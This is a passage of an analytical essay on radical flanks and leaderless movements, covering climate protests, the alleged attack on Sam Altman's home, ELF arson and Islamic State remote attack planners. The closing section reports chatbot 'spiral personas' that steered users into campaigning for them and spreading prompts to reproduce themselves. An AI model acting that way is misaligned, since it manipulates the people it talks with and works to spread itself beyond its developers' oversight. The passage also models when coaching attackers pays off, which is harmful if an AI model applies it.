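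Other researchers found that harsher protest tactics alienated people from the activists, but found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and his colleagues described climate protests to 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 people in the United Kingdom. Some read about a peaceful rally, and others about activists who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. Their samples were far smaller than the French one, so they could have missed a modest effect on the movement.

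### When a radical flank helps moderates

An extreme group may also make its moderate allies look better. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He argued that radical Black groups had led white donors to give money to moderate ones. Such claims are hard to test with historical cases, because radicals may turn to harsher methods when they see moderates having more success.

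Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by inventing the groups. In one online experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that they blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat lorries, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations.

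On a seven-point scale, support for the group whose tactics varied averaged 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it was radical. Support for the other, moderate group rose slightly, from 5.01 to 5.25, when people had just read about the radicals. The climate version of the experiment had 1,656 participants. Its radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 69 out of 100 after the peaceful description and 73 after the radical one. Both gains are small, about a seventh of the standard deviation.

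Participants seem to have judged the moderate group by contrast. After reading about stone-throwing, they saw a peaceful demonstration as less radical and so identified more with the people holding it. A radical agenda, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, had no such effect without radical tactics. The results did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents, and support for broader goals did not fall.

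The animal rights figures give a rough idea of what attribution costs. The radical group lost 0.95 points by its tactics and the moderate group gained 0.24. Suppose that a volunteer does something extreme and that a share *a* of the public thinks he belongs to the moderate group. If those people react to the moderates as participants reacted to the radicals, and everyone else reacts by contrast, the moderates' average change is

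0.24(1 − a) − 0.95a,

which is positive only when *a* is below about 0.20. By this estimate, the volunteer's act harms the moderates as soon as more than one person in five thinks he was one of theirs. The real threshold could be quite different, because participants in the experiment had no doubt about which group had done what.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured contrast between the two groups, since participants read about one right after the other. With more time between the two, people might blur them together. Opponents can also try to persuade the public that the groups are the same, which could cancel or reverse the gain. The French researchers looked for a benefit to a more moderate climate group and found no evidence of one.

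### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a small British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week by climbing onto the gantries above it. The research organisation Social Change Lab had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and question 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in Nature Sustainability in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

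The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth most (p = 0.007). But the United Nations climate conference COP27 took place at the same time, and there was no comparison group that had missed the protests. The study found that average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and that each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. That predicts a rise in support of about 0.02 points, but the actual rise was 0.06. Even if the link is causal, the protests explain only about a third of the increase.

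Support for climate policies also rose, but not because of awareness of Just Stop Oil, which had a slight, statistically insignificant association with lower support. There were signs of polarisation, as people who already disliked moderate climate groups turned a little further against climate policy.

The researchers could question people before the protests only because they knew the dates in advance. Self-starting volunteers give no such notice, so before-and-after surveys are seldom possible for their acts unless a pollster was already asking the right questions.

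Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign also shows that people can dislike a group without turning against its cause. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably, while 82% still agreed that climate change was an important issue. In a small survey of 250 people in 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 respondents could state its demand accurately.

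Politicians assigned much of the blame. Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The government also cited the group to justify new anti-protest laws, although 63% of the public had already backed making tactics such as road-blocking a crime before the group became known. In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues that named no one, 29% chose prison as the right punishment for disruptive but non-violent protest. In a 2024 survey that mentioned Just Stop Oil's activists, a majority welcomed their harsh sentences, some of four or five years. The surveys differed in wording and date, but people seem more willing to punish an act when a disliked name is attached to it. *The Growing Criminalization of Climate and Environmental Protests* (Berglund, 2025) describes a wider pattern of states and corporations stepping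 up repression of climate protest.

### Conditions that separate harm from help

Timing and audience may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) examined whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations. They used a language model to rate 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets, and compared this effect with that of coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

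When Last Generation had received more coverage over the previous 30 days, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, as did comments in left-leaning outlets, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Over longer periods the benefits disappeared, and cumulative coverage of Last Generation had a negative effect on comments in left-leaning outlets. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but the results suggest that any gain from a radical flank is short-lived and concentrated among people who already lean towards the cause.

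Mayrhofer and colleagues also suggest why laboratory studies tend to find more harm than field studies. An experiment usually measures people's first reaction to an unfamiliar group, which may be mostly annoyance, while people outside the laboratory hear about the same activists for months and may get used to them. A self-starter's act, if it is rare and shocking, is closer to the laboratory case.

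On this evidence, the group that uses extreme tactics nearly always loses support, and the effect on other groups depends largely on whether the public can tell them apart. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth had different names, members and methods, and most people had heard of at least one of them. A self-starting volunteer often belongs to no group, so reporters, politicians and readers decide which group to associate him with.

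### From disruption to violence

Most of this research concerns blocked roads and spray paint. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues come closer to violence: their radicals threw stones and advocated attacks on farmers, and the moderates still gained support. But nobody in these descriptions died, the groups were fictional, and participants read about them for only a few minutes. After a real attack, people learn the victim's name, and the trial brings the attack back into the news. Just Stop Oil received new coverage whenever its members went to court.

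Historical studies are less encouraging for violent flanks. According to Simpson and colleagues, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass non-violent campaigns with and without an armed movement alongside them and found no evidence that the armed movements helped or harmed the campaigns. Omar Wasow, a political scientist, studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that non-violent protests raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, while violence by protesters shifted news coverage towards crime and control. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 presidential election.

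Violence probably also reduces support for whoever commits it, and probably more sharply, since the harm rose steadily as actions became more extreme in the French experiment. The benefit to moderates is much less certain because it depends on the public distinguishing them from the attacker, and opponents have more reason to deny that distinction after a killing than after a traffic jam. Some people do approve of violence, and their approval can mislead a movement that hears mostly from its own sympathisers.

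### Extinction Rebellion on the London Underground

Extinction Rebellion, a British climate movement founded in 2018, lets any group that accepts its ten principles act in its name. In October 2019, during its two weeks of protests in London, some supporters proposed disrupting the Underground and the light railway in the morning rush. Many others objected, and in an informal poll about seven in ten reportedly opposed the idea no matter how it was done. A small autonomous group went ahead anyway on 17 October.

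At Canning Town station in east London, two men climbed onto the roof of a train. Furious commuters pulled one of them down, and some kicked him on the platform. Video spread within minutes. Critics pointed out that the trains were electric and that most passengers were trying to get to work, so the protest fitted poorly with a campaign against fossil fuels. Extinction Rebellion acknowledged that the protest had caused division, and some of its own members condemned it publicly.

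Opponents of the action could not stop it, because no body in the movement had the power to enforce a ban. This was another case of the unilateralist's curse, except that the group had heard the majority's opinion and discounted it. The movement had also given up its best defence against blame, which was to say that the people responsible were outsiders. The man who shot Frick was an outsider, but the people on the train had as much right to the movement's name as anyone who had voted against them.

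The later steps of backlash are harder to attribute to the Canning Town protest. The police had banned the protests across London three days earlier, a ban the High Court later ruled unlawful. Berglund and colleagues found that media attention to Extinction Rebellion peaked in April 2019, at more than 4,000 mentions in a month, and they link the movement's loss of momentum to the pandemic. The movement has since turned away from disruptive tactics, and disgust at the Underground protest may be one of many reasons.

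In January 2022 a jury acquitted three Christian activists, one of them in his eighties, who had stopped a train at Shadwell on the same morning. The jurors were more lenient than the commuters, but they had days to hear the defendants' reasons, while passengers on the platform had only a delayed train and a banner to go on.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The claims against the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 remain allegations. Duffy reports that, according to the FBI's complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed the risk AI poses to humanity and killing Altman, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. His lawyer called the case a "property crime, at best".

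He had been in contact with two campaign groups. PauseAI's moderator warned him in early December, according to The Decoder, after he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". Stop AI, which wants to halt advanced AI development altogether, said he had asked on its forum earlier this year whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after he was told it would. Both groups condemned the attack. Stop AI added that its co-founders had left, at its insistence, after "provocative statements regarding violence" the year before.

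People quickly linked other incidents to the attack. Two days later, news spread of a second attack on Altman's home, but police had arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the incident had nothing to do with Altman. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* mentions another case from the same week, in which someone fired 13 bullets at the door of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre. The shooter left a note opposing data centres. The article found no demonstrable ties between the attacks. Mauro Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, told the paper that "lone wolves" was still an inaccurate label because such people are part of a digital ecosystem.

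Critics blamed some campaigners' rhetoric. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about hostility to AI, said that warnings of extinction radicalise the most vulnerable people. Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, said that the rhetoric of the "pause/stop crowd" was out of control and had always had the potential to cause violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to treating all critics of AI as doomers, though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

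The critics have some evidence, since the accused man's essays, including "A Eulogy for Man", are about human extinction, not jobs or electricity bills. But the blogger thezvi, who thinks it likely that AI will kill everyone, points out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nobody knows how far campaigners' rhetoric influenced the man and how far he sought out a server that suited views he already had. Thezvi also notes that political violence has become more prominent in the United States on issues unrelated to AI.

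It would also be hard to keep such warnings from reaching people, because AI companies issue them too. Anthropic told investors in the autumn of 2026 that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a newspaper report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Campaigners who believe the risk is real can't stop warning about it without giving up the campaign.

The more useful part of the criticism concerns how campaigners describe people. Thezvi, who defends most of those worried about AI, asks a minority to stop calling lab employees murderers or evil and saying that the labs brought violence on themselves. Unlike a warning about a technology, an accusation of mass murder identifies a target. A listener who takes the accusation literally may conclude that violence is justified, even if the speaker would be horrified by it.

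PauseAI replied that people with legitimate fears and no peaceful way to act on them are more likely to act alone. This is plausible but hard to prove. Uysal's *‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’* examined willingness to join confrontational protest in three political contexts. The best predictors were the beliefs that confrontation works and that protest violence is legitimate. Doubts about whether peaceful methods work did not directly predict willingness. If the same holds for lone attackers, a peaceful outlet alone won't dissuade someone who thinks violence is justified and effective, so the groups' moral condemnation may matter more than their petitions. But the study was about collective action, and neither explanation may fit the accused, whose lawyer says he was in a mental health crisis.

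There is little evidence on whether PauseAI lost support after the attack. Pollsters had no reason to ask about such a small group in the weeks beforehand, and commenters who cheered the attack online are a poor guide to public opinion. The sociologist Doug McAdam expected the wider movement to gain visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe. PauseAI's recruitment does not suggest a collapse. After OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July, weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100, and they reached 681 in the week that a departing Anthropic researcher warned AI could kill everyone. But these increases reflect that summer's news more than the April attack, and without figures from before the attack, nobody can tell how much support, if any, PauseAI lost because of it.

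### Civil disobedience among AI safety activists

PauseAI forbids its members to use violence, civil resistance or direct action. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, reports that two of Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI and bonded over their wish to use civil resistance and direct action. Pull The Plug, a British group launched in January 2026 with about 300 members, also favours direct action. In the autumn its activists interrupted a technology industry dinner in London to shout slogans against the chip maker Nvidia.

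The disagreement has sharpened since. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters gathered at its San Francisco headquarters (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike there. He wants the company to lobby for a treaty on AI and to stop using AI to improve its own models, and he told reporters it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to go more than 40 days (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, observes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

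Supporters of direct action can point to that gap. If AI may soon kill everyone, a petition looks like a feeble response, and outsiders may reasonably wonder whether the petitioners mean it. The case for PauseAI's rule is that a movement that tolerates illegal acts has more trouble saying where it draws the line, and that each step up in disruption loses support. The experiments offer only partial guidance, because a hunger strike harms only the striker and a heckled dinner is a minor nuisance. Neither is much like a blocked motorway, though human barricades would be closer.

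PauseAI's ban also has a side effect that may help the group. People who want more confrontation leave and form their own groups, so the public can compare a moderate faction with a radical one. Simpson and colleagues found a benefit in roughly this arrangement, provided people can tell the two factions apart. That may be hard here, because PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and warn of the same danger, Ball criticised them in a single phrase, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted on both groups' servers.

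## Steering volunteers without commanding them, and choosing not to steer

PauseAI can remove people from its chat server but do little else to control them, and leaders who depend on strangers seldom have more power than that. Such leaders can still influence volunteers by publishing rules in advance, by praising or criticising an act afterwards, or by finding volunteers online and coaching them one at a time. These methods restore some strategic control but have drawbacks, and for some goals leaving volunteers alone works better.

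### The Earth Liberation Front's guidelines

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) was a name that environmental saboteurs used when they claimed an attack. It had no members, headquarters or commanders. *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare* (Joosse, 2014) traces it to Britain in 1992, where some activists in Earth First!, a radical environmental network, were frustrated that the network wanted to abandon illegal methods. By 1997 people were using the name in the United States. Craig Rosebraugh, one of two American publicists for the ELF, told newcomers that they had no realistic chance of joining an existing cell and should form their own.

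Under the three guidelines on the ELF's website, activists were to cause economic damage to those who profit from destroying nature, inform the public about that destruction, and take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or not. After an attack, those responsible sent an anonymous message to Rosebraugh or his colleague Leslie James Pickering, who publicised it and gave interviews.

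These arrangements gave the movement a say over the type of target and the level of force. The publicists had some influence over attribution, but nobody controlled the timing.

The ELF's short guidelines helped it attract volunteers. Joosse (2007), in *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion*, argues that because the ELF asked people to agree on so little, it could draw on those with very different beliefs, who would have quarrelled in an ordinary organisation. If he is right, every extra rule would have driven away some volunteers. Leader and Probst (2003), in *The Earth Liberation Front and Environmental Terrorism*, estimate that the ELF and its sister movement, the Animal Liberation Front, committed some 600 crimes between 1996 and 2002, causing about $43 million in damage.

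The rule against harming people seems to have held fairly well. When a scientist whose laboratory had been burned down by ELF arsonists tried to rebut the claim that no one had ever died in an ELF action, he spoke of the danger to firefighters but named no victim. Luck must have played a part, since arson can always kill. The rule also worked partly by definition, because anyone who set out to kill would have been breaking the conditions for using the ELF name. And a ban on killing is fairly easy to apply because it requires no special knowledge of the target, whereas a volunteer who is supposed to attack only those who profit from destroying nature has to find out who they are.

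### The University of Washington arson

On 21 May 2001 arsonists burned down Merrill Hall, part of the University of Washington's Center for Urban Horticulture in Seattle. The fire caused $4.1 million in damage, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Arsonists destroy Merrill Hall in $4.1 million blaze*, and a poplar nursery in Oregon was set on fire at the same time. A message in the ELF's name said the target was Toby Bradshaw, who studied poplar genetics, and accused him of releasing "mutant genes" that would irreversibly harm forests.

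Gillespie writes in *UW rebuilds firebombed horticulture center* that the arsonists wrongly thought Bradshaw was genetically engineering trees. This account is almost correct. According to a University of Washington fact sheet, its researchers had bred thousands of poplar seedlings by ordinary cross-pollination, but the centre also had 80 plants from Oregon State University with genes inserted from other poplars. Bradshaw said he had never released an engineered plant into the environment. The Oregon fire seems to have been a similar mistake. The nursery's managers told reporters that they grew no engineered trees there, but Grist noted that a university genetics group used to own the land, so the arsonists may have relied on old information.

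Bradshaw lost his books and artwork but kept his data, seeds and DNA stocks, and he said his situation had improved since the fire. His colleagues fared much worse, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Urban Horticulture Center rises from the ashes after arson*. The fire destroyed 93 of 100 cuttings that staff had taken to save the showy stickseed, a plant that grows wild in only one place. It also damaged a public gardening library and the offices of people who taught conservation and wetland restoration. Environmental groups denounced the arson, and the state legislature promptly voted to fund rebuilding.

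The arsonists apparently shared the movement's goal of stopping genetic engineering, and they followed the rule about force, so there was hardly any preference gap. They failed because of an information gap. No published rule could have closed it, because a rule can describe the right kind of target without settling whether a particular professor fits the description, but a commander could have told them to check.

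The publicists could not correct the mistake either, because they received a claim only after the attack. Joosse found that the peculiar role of such spokesmen made it harder for them to spread the movement's message. They had no part in choosing the acts that reporters asked them about.

Using a separate name did help with attribution. Judi Bari, a leader of Earth First! in the United States, praised the English arrangement, in which Earth First! kept to non-violent civil disobedience and the ELF carried out sabotage. But outsiders did not always respect such distinctions, and the ELF's restraint did not win it much leniency. Joosse notes that the FBI consistently conflated the ELF with the Animal Liberation Front, and in 2005 an FBI official called the two kinds of activism together the leading domestic terrorism threat.

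A movement without members also has trouble protecting its rules. In the summer of 2002, after a fire at a US Forest Service research station in Pennsylvania, a message in the ELF's name said the group would "no longer hesitate to pick up the gun". No leader had the authority to approve or withdraw the threat, so each sympathiser could decide whether the guideline against harming people still applied.

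### Praise and correction after Orlando

Sympathisers learn from what happens to earlier acts as well as from written rules. *Notes to the underground* (Brown, 2020) uses interviews with former ELF affiliates to examine how claims of responsibility helped to organise the group's activity, besides signalling to outsiders. A leader can try to use this by commenting on each act so that the next volunteer knows what he liked about it.

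On 12 June 2016 Omar Mateen, who had declared allegiance to the Islamic State, killed 49 people at Pulse, a gay nightclub in Orlando, Florida. The Islamic State claimed the attack, but neither it nor al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen (AQAP) had sent him. On 23 June AQAP released a four-page pamphlet about the shooting. Segal (2016), *New AQAP Publication Encourages Additional Attacks Following Orlando*, written for the ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism, quotes its stated aim to "follow-up, guide, put right and correct" lone attacks so that they would serve the movement's general policy.

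The branch praised Mateen but regretted his choice of victims. According to Rediff's *Qaeda praises Orlando gunman; asks jihadists to target whites* (2016), it wanted future attackers to avoid minorities so that nobody would mistake their attacks for hate crimes. An analysis reproduced on the University of Toledo's Global & Disaster Medicine site adds that the branch blamed his choice of victims for news coverage that focused on the minority he attacked instead of what the branch called his real motive, retaliation for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

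This was a realistic worry. The shooting was supposed to send a political message, but it left the public arguing about what the message was. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, listed some of the explanations people offered, including that it was a hate crime and not terrorism, or that the gunman was mentally ill.

Commenting afterwards therefore gives a leader another chance to influence how people attribute an act, including its motive. It may also slightly influence the next volunteer's choice of target, because a judgement on a real case is easier to follow than a general rule. The leader takes little risk because he comments publicly and contacts nobody directly.

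But the comment came after the attack, and the praise weakened the correction. A sympathiser who read the pamphlet learned that the branch would have preferred other victims, but would still celebrate an attacker who chose badly. Condemning Mateen would have made the lesson about targets clearer, but it might have put off the admirers the branch was trying to encourage. Leaders who praise nearly every attack also soon lose the ability to steer volunteers by withholding praise.

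The branch also seems to have applied its standards unevenly. Its next guide praised the man who killed 86 people in Nice on 14 July 2016. Many of the dead were Muslims, whose deaths bin Laden had told his affiliates to avoid. The branch may have cared more about the news coverage, which in Nice did not focus on the victims' identity. It would be hard to show that any later attacker changed his plans because of either guide.

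When leaders do not comment, supporters may draw their own conclusions. In November 2015, after the attacks in Paris, journalists wrongly reported that a woman had blown herself up during a police raid. Jihadists online then debated whether the Islamic State, which generally disavowed the use of women as suicide bombers, now approved of it, according to a commentary by AVERT, an Australian research network. Supporters may have come to believe that it did, and some women may have acted without waiting for approval. The organisation had added to the confusion by sometimes using women in attacks it guided from a distance.

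### Coaching volunteers from a distance

The Islamic State turned to remote guidance partly because its better option, sending trained fighters home, had become harder. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) attributes this to military pressure, police work and tighter security on the Turkish border. The group's leaders came to rely on planners who recruited and advised local sympathisers through encrypted messaging apps.

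Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017), in *ISIL's Virtual Planners*, call virtual planning a critical innovation and compare it with the methods of the al-Qaeda preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. His sermons and writings influenced about 90 known extremists in the United States and Europe, but he could mostly only issue a call and hope that somebody responded. A planner could answer questions, calm doubts, and apply some of the social pressure that members of a cell put on one another. Planners worked on regions whose languages they spoke, and Indian officials believed that one of them was in touch with more than 800 people in India.

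The planners had some of the control that ordinary leaders have and Awlaki lacked. They could choose among the people who contacted them, advise on a particular plan and offer rewards, though they could not punish anyone. Emanuel Lutchman of Rochester, New York, wanted to travel to Libya and join the Islamic State. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, a planner in Syria, told him that he first had to prove himself with an attack at home, promised to vouch for him afterwards, and set the date for New Year's Eve 2015. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, by Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, describes this case and thirteen others using American court records.

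Some volunteers asked for guidance. A man in New York wrote to Junaid Hussein to ask whether an attack his friend was planning was religiously permissible, and Hussein approved it. A planner who receives such a request has an effective veto, which Atiyah did not have over Zarqawi.

Planners had the most control over attribution. They repeatedly asked volunteers for a video or written pledge of allegiance before an attack, which the organisation could publish afterwards. After the attack on a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, some commentators suspected the Islamic State of claiming an attack it had nothing to do with. Four days after the attack, it released a video of the attacker pledging loyalty to its leader, and investigators found that he had been in contact with its operatives at least once. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens point out that such contacts also made it easier for the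 group to claim attacks in which it had played little part.

Planners controlled targets and timing only as long as the volunteer kept agreeing. Rachid Kassim, a French planner, had Sarah Hervouët record a pledge and write farewell letters for an attack in southern France, but she lost her nerve. He then put her in touch with women planning a different attack in Paris, which failed. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman present this as evidence of his agility, and he did keep a volunteer he would otherwise have lost, but the location changed because she was reluctant.

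Hussein had less control over Usaamah Rahim of Boston. The two had discussed and settled on a target, a woman who had organised an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad, but Rahim then told an accomplice that he couldn't wait and would attack police officers instead. Investigators approached him that day, and he was shot dead after he threatened them with a knife. Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, a Minnesota man whom Hussein and a colleague also asked to carry out an attack, refused.

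It is also unclear whose control the planners were restoring. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman describe them as part of a strict global hierarchy organized by region, but Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens say it remains unclear whether they took direction from senior figures or acted independently. If they acted independently, the Islamic State's leaders had acquired another layer of agents whose aims differed from their own.

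### Why coaching exposed plots

Coached plots did badly in the United States. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens counted 38 plots and attacks there inspired by the Islamic State between March 2014 and March 2017, at least eight of which involved online contact with a planner. Only one of those eight, the attack on the cartoon exhibition in Garland, Texas, reached its intended target, and both gunmen died before they could get inside. It is also the case in which Hussein's role in the planning is least certain.

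Contact between planners and volunteers raised the risk of discovery because encryption protects a conversation but not the search for someone to talk to. Lutchman found al-Sudani's details in a document that the Islamic State had put online, where the police could read it too. Planners and volunteers who had never met also had no good way to check who they were dealing with. All three accomplices Lutchman recruited were working for the FBI. Al-Sudani introduced another volunteer, Mohamed Jalloh, to a contact in the United States who turned out to be an FBI informant. The authorities began watching Rahim's group partly because of its contact with Hussein, who gave Rahim instructions.

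The record doesn't show how much of the failure was due to coaching. Many sympathisers who never spoke to a planner also gave themselves away through their posts, and planners may have attracted the more talkative ones. A coached plot that nobody detected would not appear in the court records as coached. Results in Europe were worse for the police in one sense, since a study cited by Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens found online instruction in 19 of 38 plots and attacks there. But Kassim is thought to have been behind more than half of the 17 plots the French authorities stopped in 2016, which suggests that a busy planner can also be a useful lead for investigators.

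Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman acknowledge that remotely guided cells are easier to intercept, but they claim that the method does not put the network's key operatives at risk of capture or death. This was doubtful even when they wrote. Of the five influential planners whom Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens single out, four had died by the middle of 2016 and the fifth was under arrest, so the trade-off between security and control had affected the planners as well as the volunteers. An analysis in Lawfare counts 57 plots that the Islamic State directed remotely between 2014 and 2020, with a drastic fall after 2016.

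### The case for leaving volunteers alone

In September 2014, while an American-led coalition was bombing the Islamic State, the group's spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, called on sympathisers in the coalition's countries to attack where they lived. He said the victims could be civilians or soldiers and told listeners not to wait for anyone's permission. *The Smallest Act You Do in Their Lands* (Zammit, 2024), a study of 129 Australian supporters, takes its title from a similar appeal, in which the smallest act in the West ranked above the biggest act in the caliphate.

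These appeals required very little of volunteers, and some people responded. Zammit (2018), in *Which Australian terrorist plots have been directly connected to Islamic State*, counts six violent incidents in Australia in the Islamic State's name between September 2014 and October 2018, and notes that people often disagreed about what part, if any, the group played in them. The Henry Jackson Society's *We Will Conquer Your Rome* (2019) looked at about thirty early plots in the West with some link to the Islamic State. The group's fighters had directed one and encouraged five others without giving operational guidance.

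Choosing not to steer volunteers is rational if the goal is fear. People feel less safe when anybody might be a victim, so an attacker who picks a target for bad reasons, or for none, still achieves most of what the leader wants. The leader can broadcast to everyone without exposing anyone. He keeps volunteers whom a strict rule would have excluded, and he can claim the attacks that succeed without answering for the volunteers who fail. Timing also matters little to a leader who is not negotiating with anyone.

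Exhausting the enemy is another goal that fits. Abu Musab al-Suri, an al-Qaeda strategist whose ideas Joosse discusses, expected individuals and small independent groups to do this and prepare the way for an open struggle for territory. Each attack adds a little to the strain on the enemy, whoever the victims are.

The case is weaker if the Islamic State also wanted the coalition to stop its air strikes. To win a concession like that, a leader has to persuade a government that the attacks will end if it gives way, but he can't call off attacks by strangers. Attacks on random civilians may also make it harder for a government to back down.

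The Islamic State was running planners during the same years, which also counts somewhat against the case. Its leaders may have thought better-chosen targets were worth some risk. They may also have valued coaching because someone who would never have acted on a speech might act after weeks of private encouragement. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman think continuous contact may well have brought in more recruits. If that was its main benefit, the planners are poor evidence that the Islamic State cared much about who the victims were.

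### When aim matters

In the simplified model used earlier, contacting a volunteer is worthwhile only if the chance of exposing the plan is smaller than ρ(1 + L), where ρ is her chance of choosing badly and L is the harm a bad choice does. But a bad choice can also do the leader some good. If a good choice is worth 1 to him and a bad one is worth *w*, the limit becomes ρ(1 − w), which is also the value he loses on average because she may choose badly.

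With ρ at 0.3, the limit on acceptable exposure risk was 0.6 when a bad choice did as much harm as a good one did good. If a bad choice is still worth 0.8, compared with 1 for a good one, the limit falls to 0.06. Even a volunteer who always chose badly would reduce this leader's payoff by only 0.2, so he should never accept a risk of exposure above one in five to improve a volunteer's choices.

The same calculation applies to rules. A rule that makes every volunteer choose well but puts some of them off helps only if the share who leave is smaller than ρ(1 − w). In the first of these cases, the rule helps if the leader loses less than 60% of his volunteers, and in the second, only if he loses less than 6%.

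Volunteers' choice of target therefore matters more when the leader's goal depends on it. This is also true of peaceful movements. A campaign that wants a million signatures on a petition loses little if a volunteer collects hers in the wrong town, but a campaign that needs one particular senator's vote gets almost nothing from a volunteer who works in the wrong state. Two organisations with much the same enemies valued the Orlando shooting differently. The Islamic State claimed it without any public regret, while al-Qaeda's branch, which wanted Americans to connect the violence with their government's wars, thought the choice of victims had reduced its value.

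| Method | Target | Timing | Level of force | Attribution | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | General type only | None | Some | Some, with a separate name and publicists | Volunteers misjudge the facts, and anyone can use the name |
| Comment afterwards | Slight, for later acts | None | Slight, for later acts | Some | It comes too late for the act itself, and praise rewards mistakes |
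| Remote guidance | Considerable while the volunteer agrees | Some | Some | Strong | It exposes volunteers and planners |
| No steering | None | None | None | The leader can still claim or disown the act | High if the goal depends on the target, otherwise low |

A leader's goals can change after he has chosen not to steer. If he later wants to negotiate, or to win over people he used to threaten, a badly chosen attack may do his cause great harm, even if it would once have served him nearly as well as any other. But his old appeal keeps circulating. American forces killed Awlaki in 2011, and his recordings later influenced the bombers of the Boston Marathon in 2013, the attackers in San Bernardino in 2015 and the gunman at the Pulse nightclub.

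## People who have acted on behalf of AI systems

Unlike Awlaki's recordings, a chatbot can answer questions, remember earlier conversations and adapt its advice. The Islamic State's planners worked with recruits in much the same way, but a chatbot can do this with millions of people at once. Since 2025, some users have campaigned on behalf of their chatbots, and a lawsuit alleges that one man armed himself to free his chatbot.

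These cases differ in who chose the act, how far the AI steered the person towards it, and whether the act benefited the AI. Nobody knows whether current AI systems have interests, but an act can benefit a system in a weaker sense, by advancing a goal that someone gave it or bringing about something requested in its own messages.

### Spiral personas

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had developed psychosis. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mainly on Reddit, and avoided AI help in case AI systems had a reason to sabotage the work. She found that psychosis was the exception, and that many more users believed they had "awakened" a persona (the character a chatbot presents in conversation) and had started to post and argue on its behalf.

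Most cases began with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in ChatGPT in May 2024. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April. She suspects that an update OpenAI made on 27 March caused the rise. The update that many people blamed, notorious for making the model flatter users, came at the end of April, after the rise had started.

The typical user first introduced the persona on Reddit by posting a long statement it had written. The account then posted less about the user's old interests, and within a month or two a project began. Some users published prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved files from which a persona could reappear later, ran forums and websites, or campaigned for AI rights. Many posted manifestos, often hoping that AI companies would train future models on them. Lopez calls the characters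 spiral personas because quasi-religious ideas about spirals and "recursion" ran through all this. She tried a few of the prompts on the newer GPT-5, and about half produced something similar.

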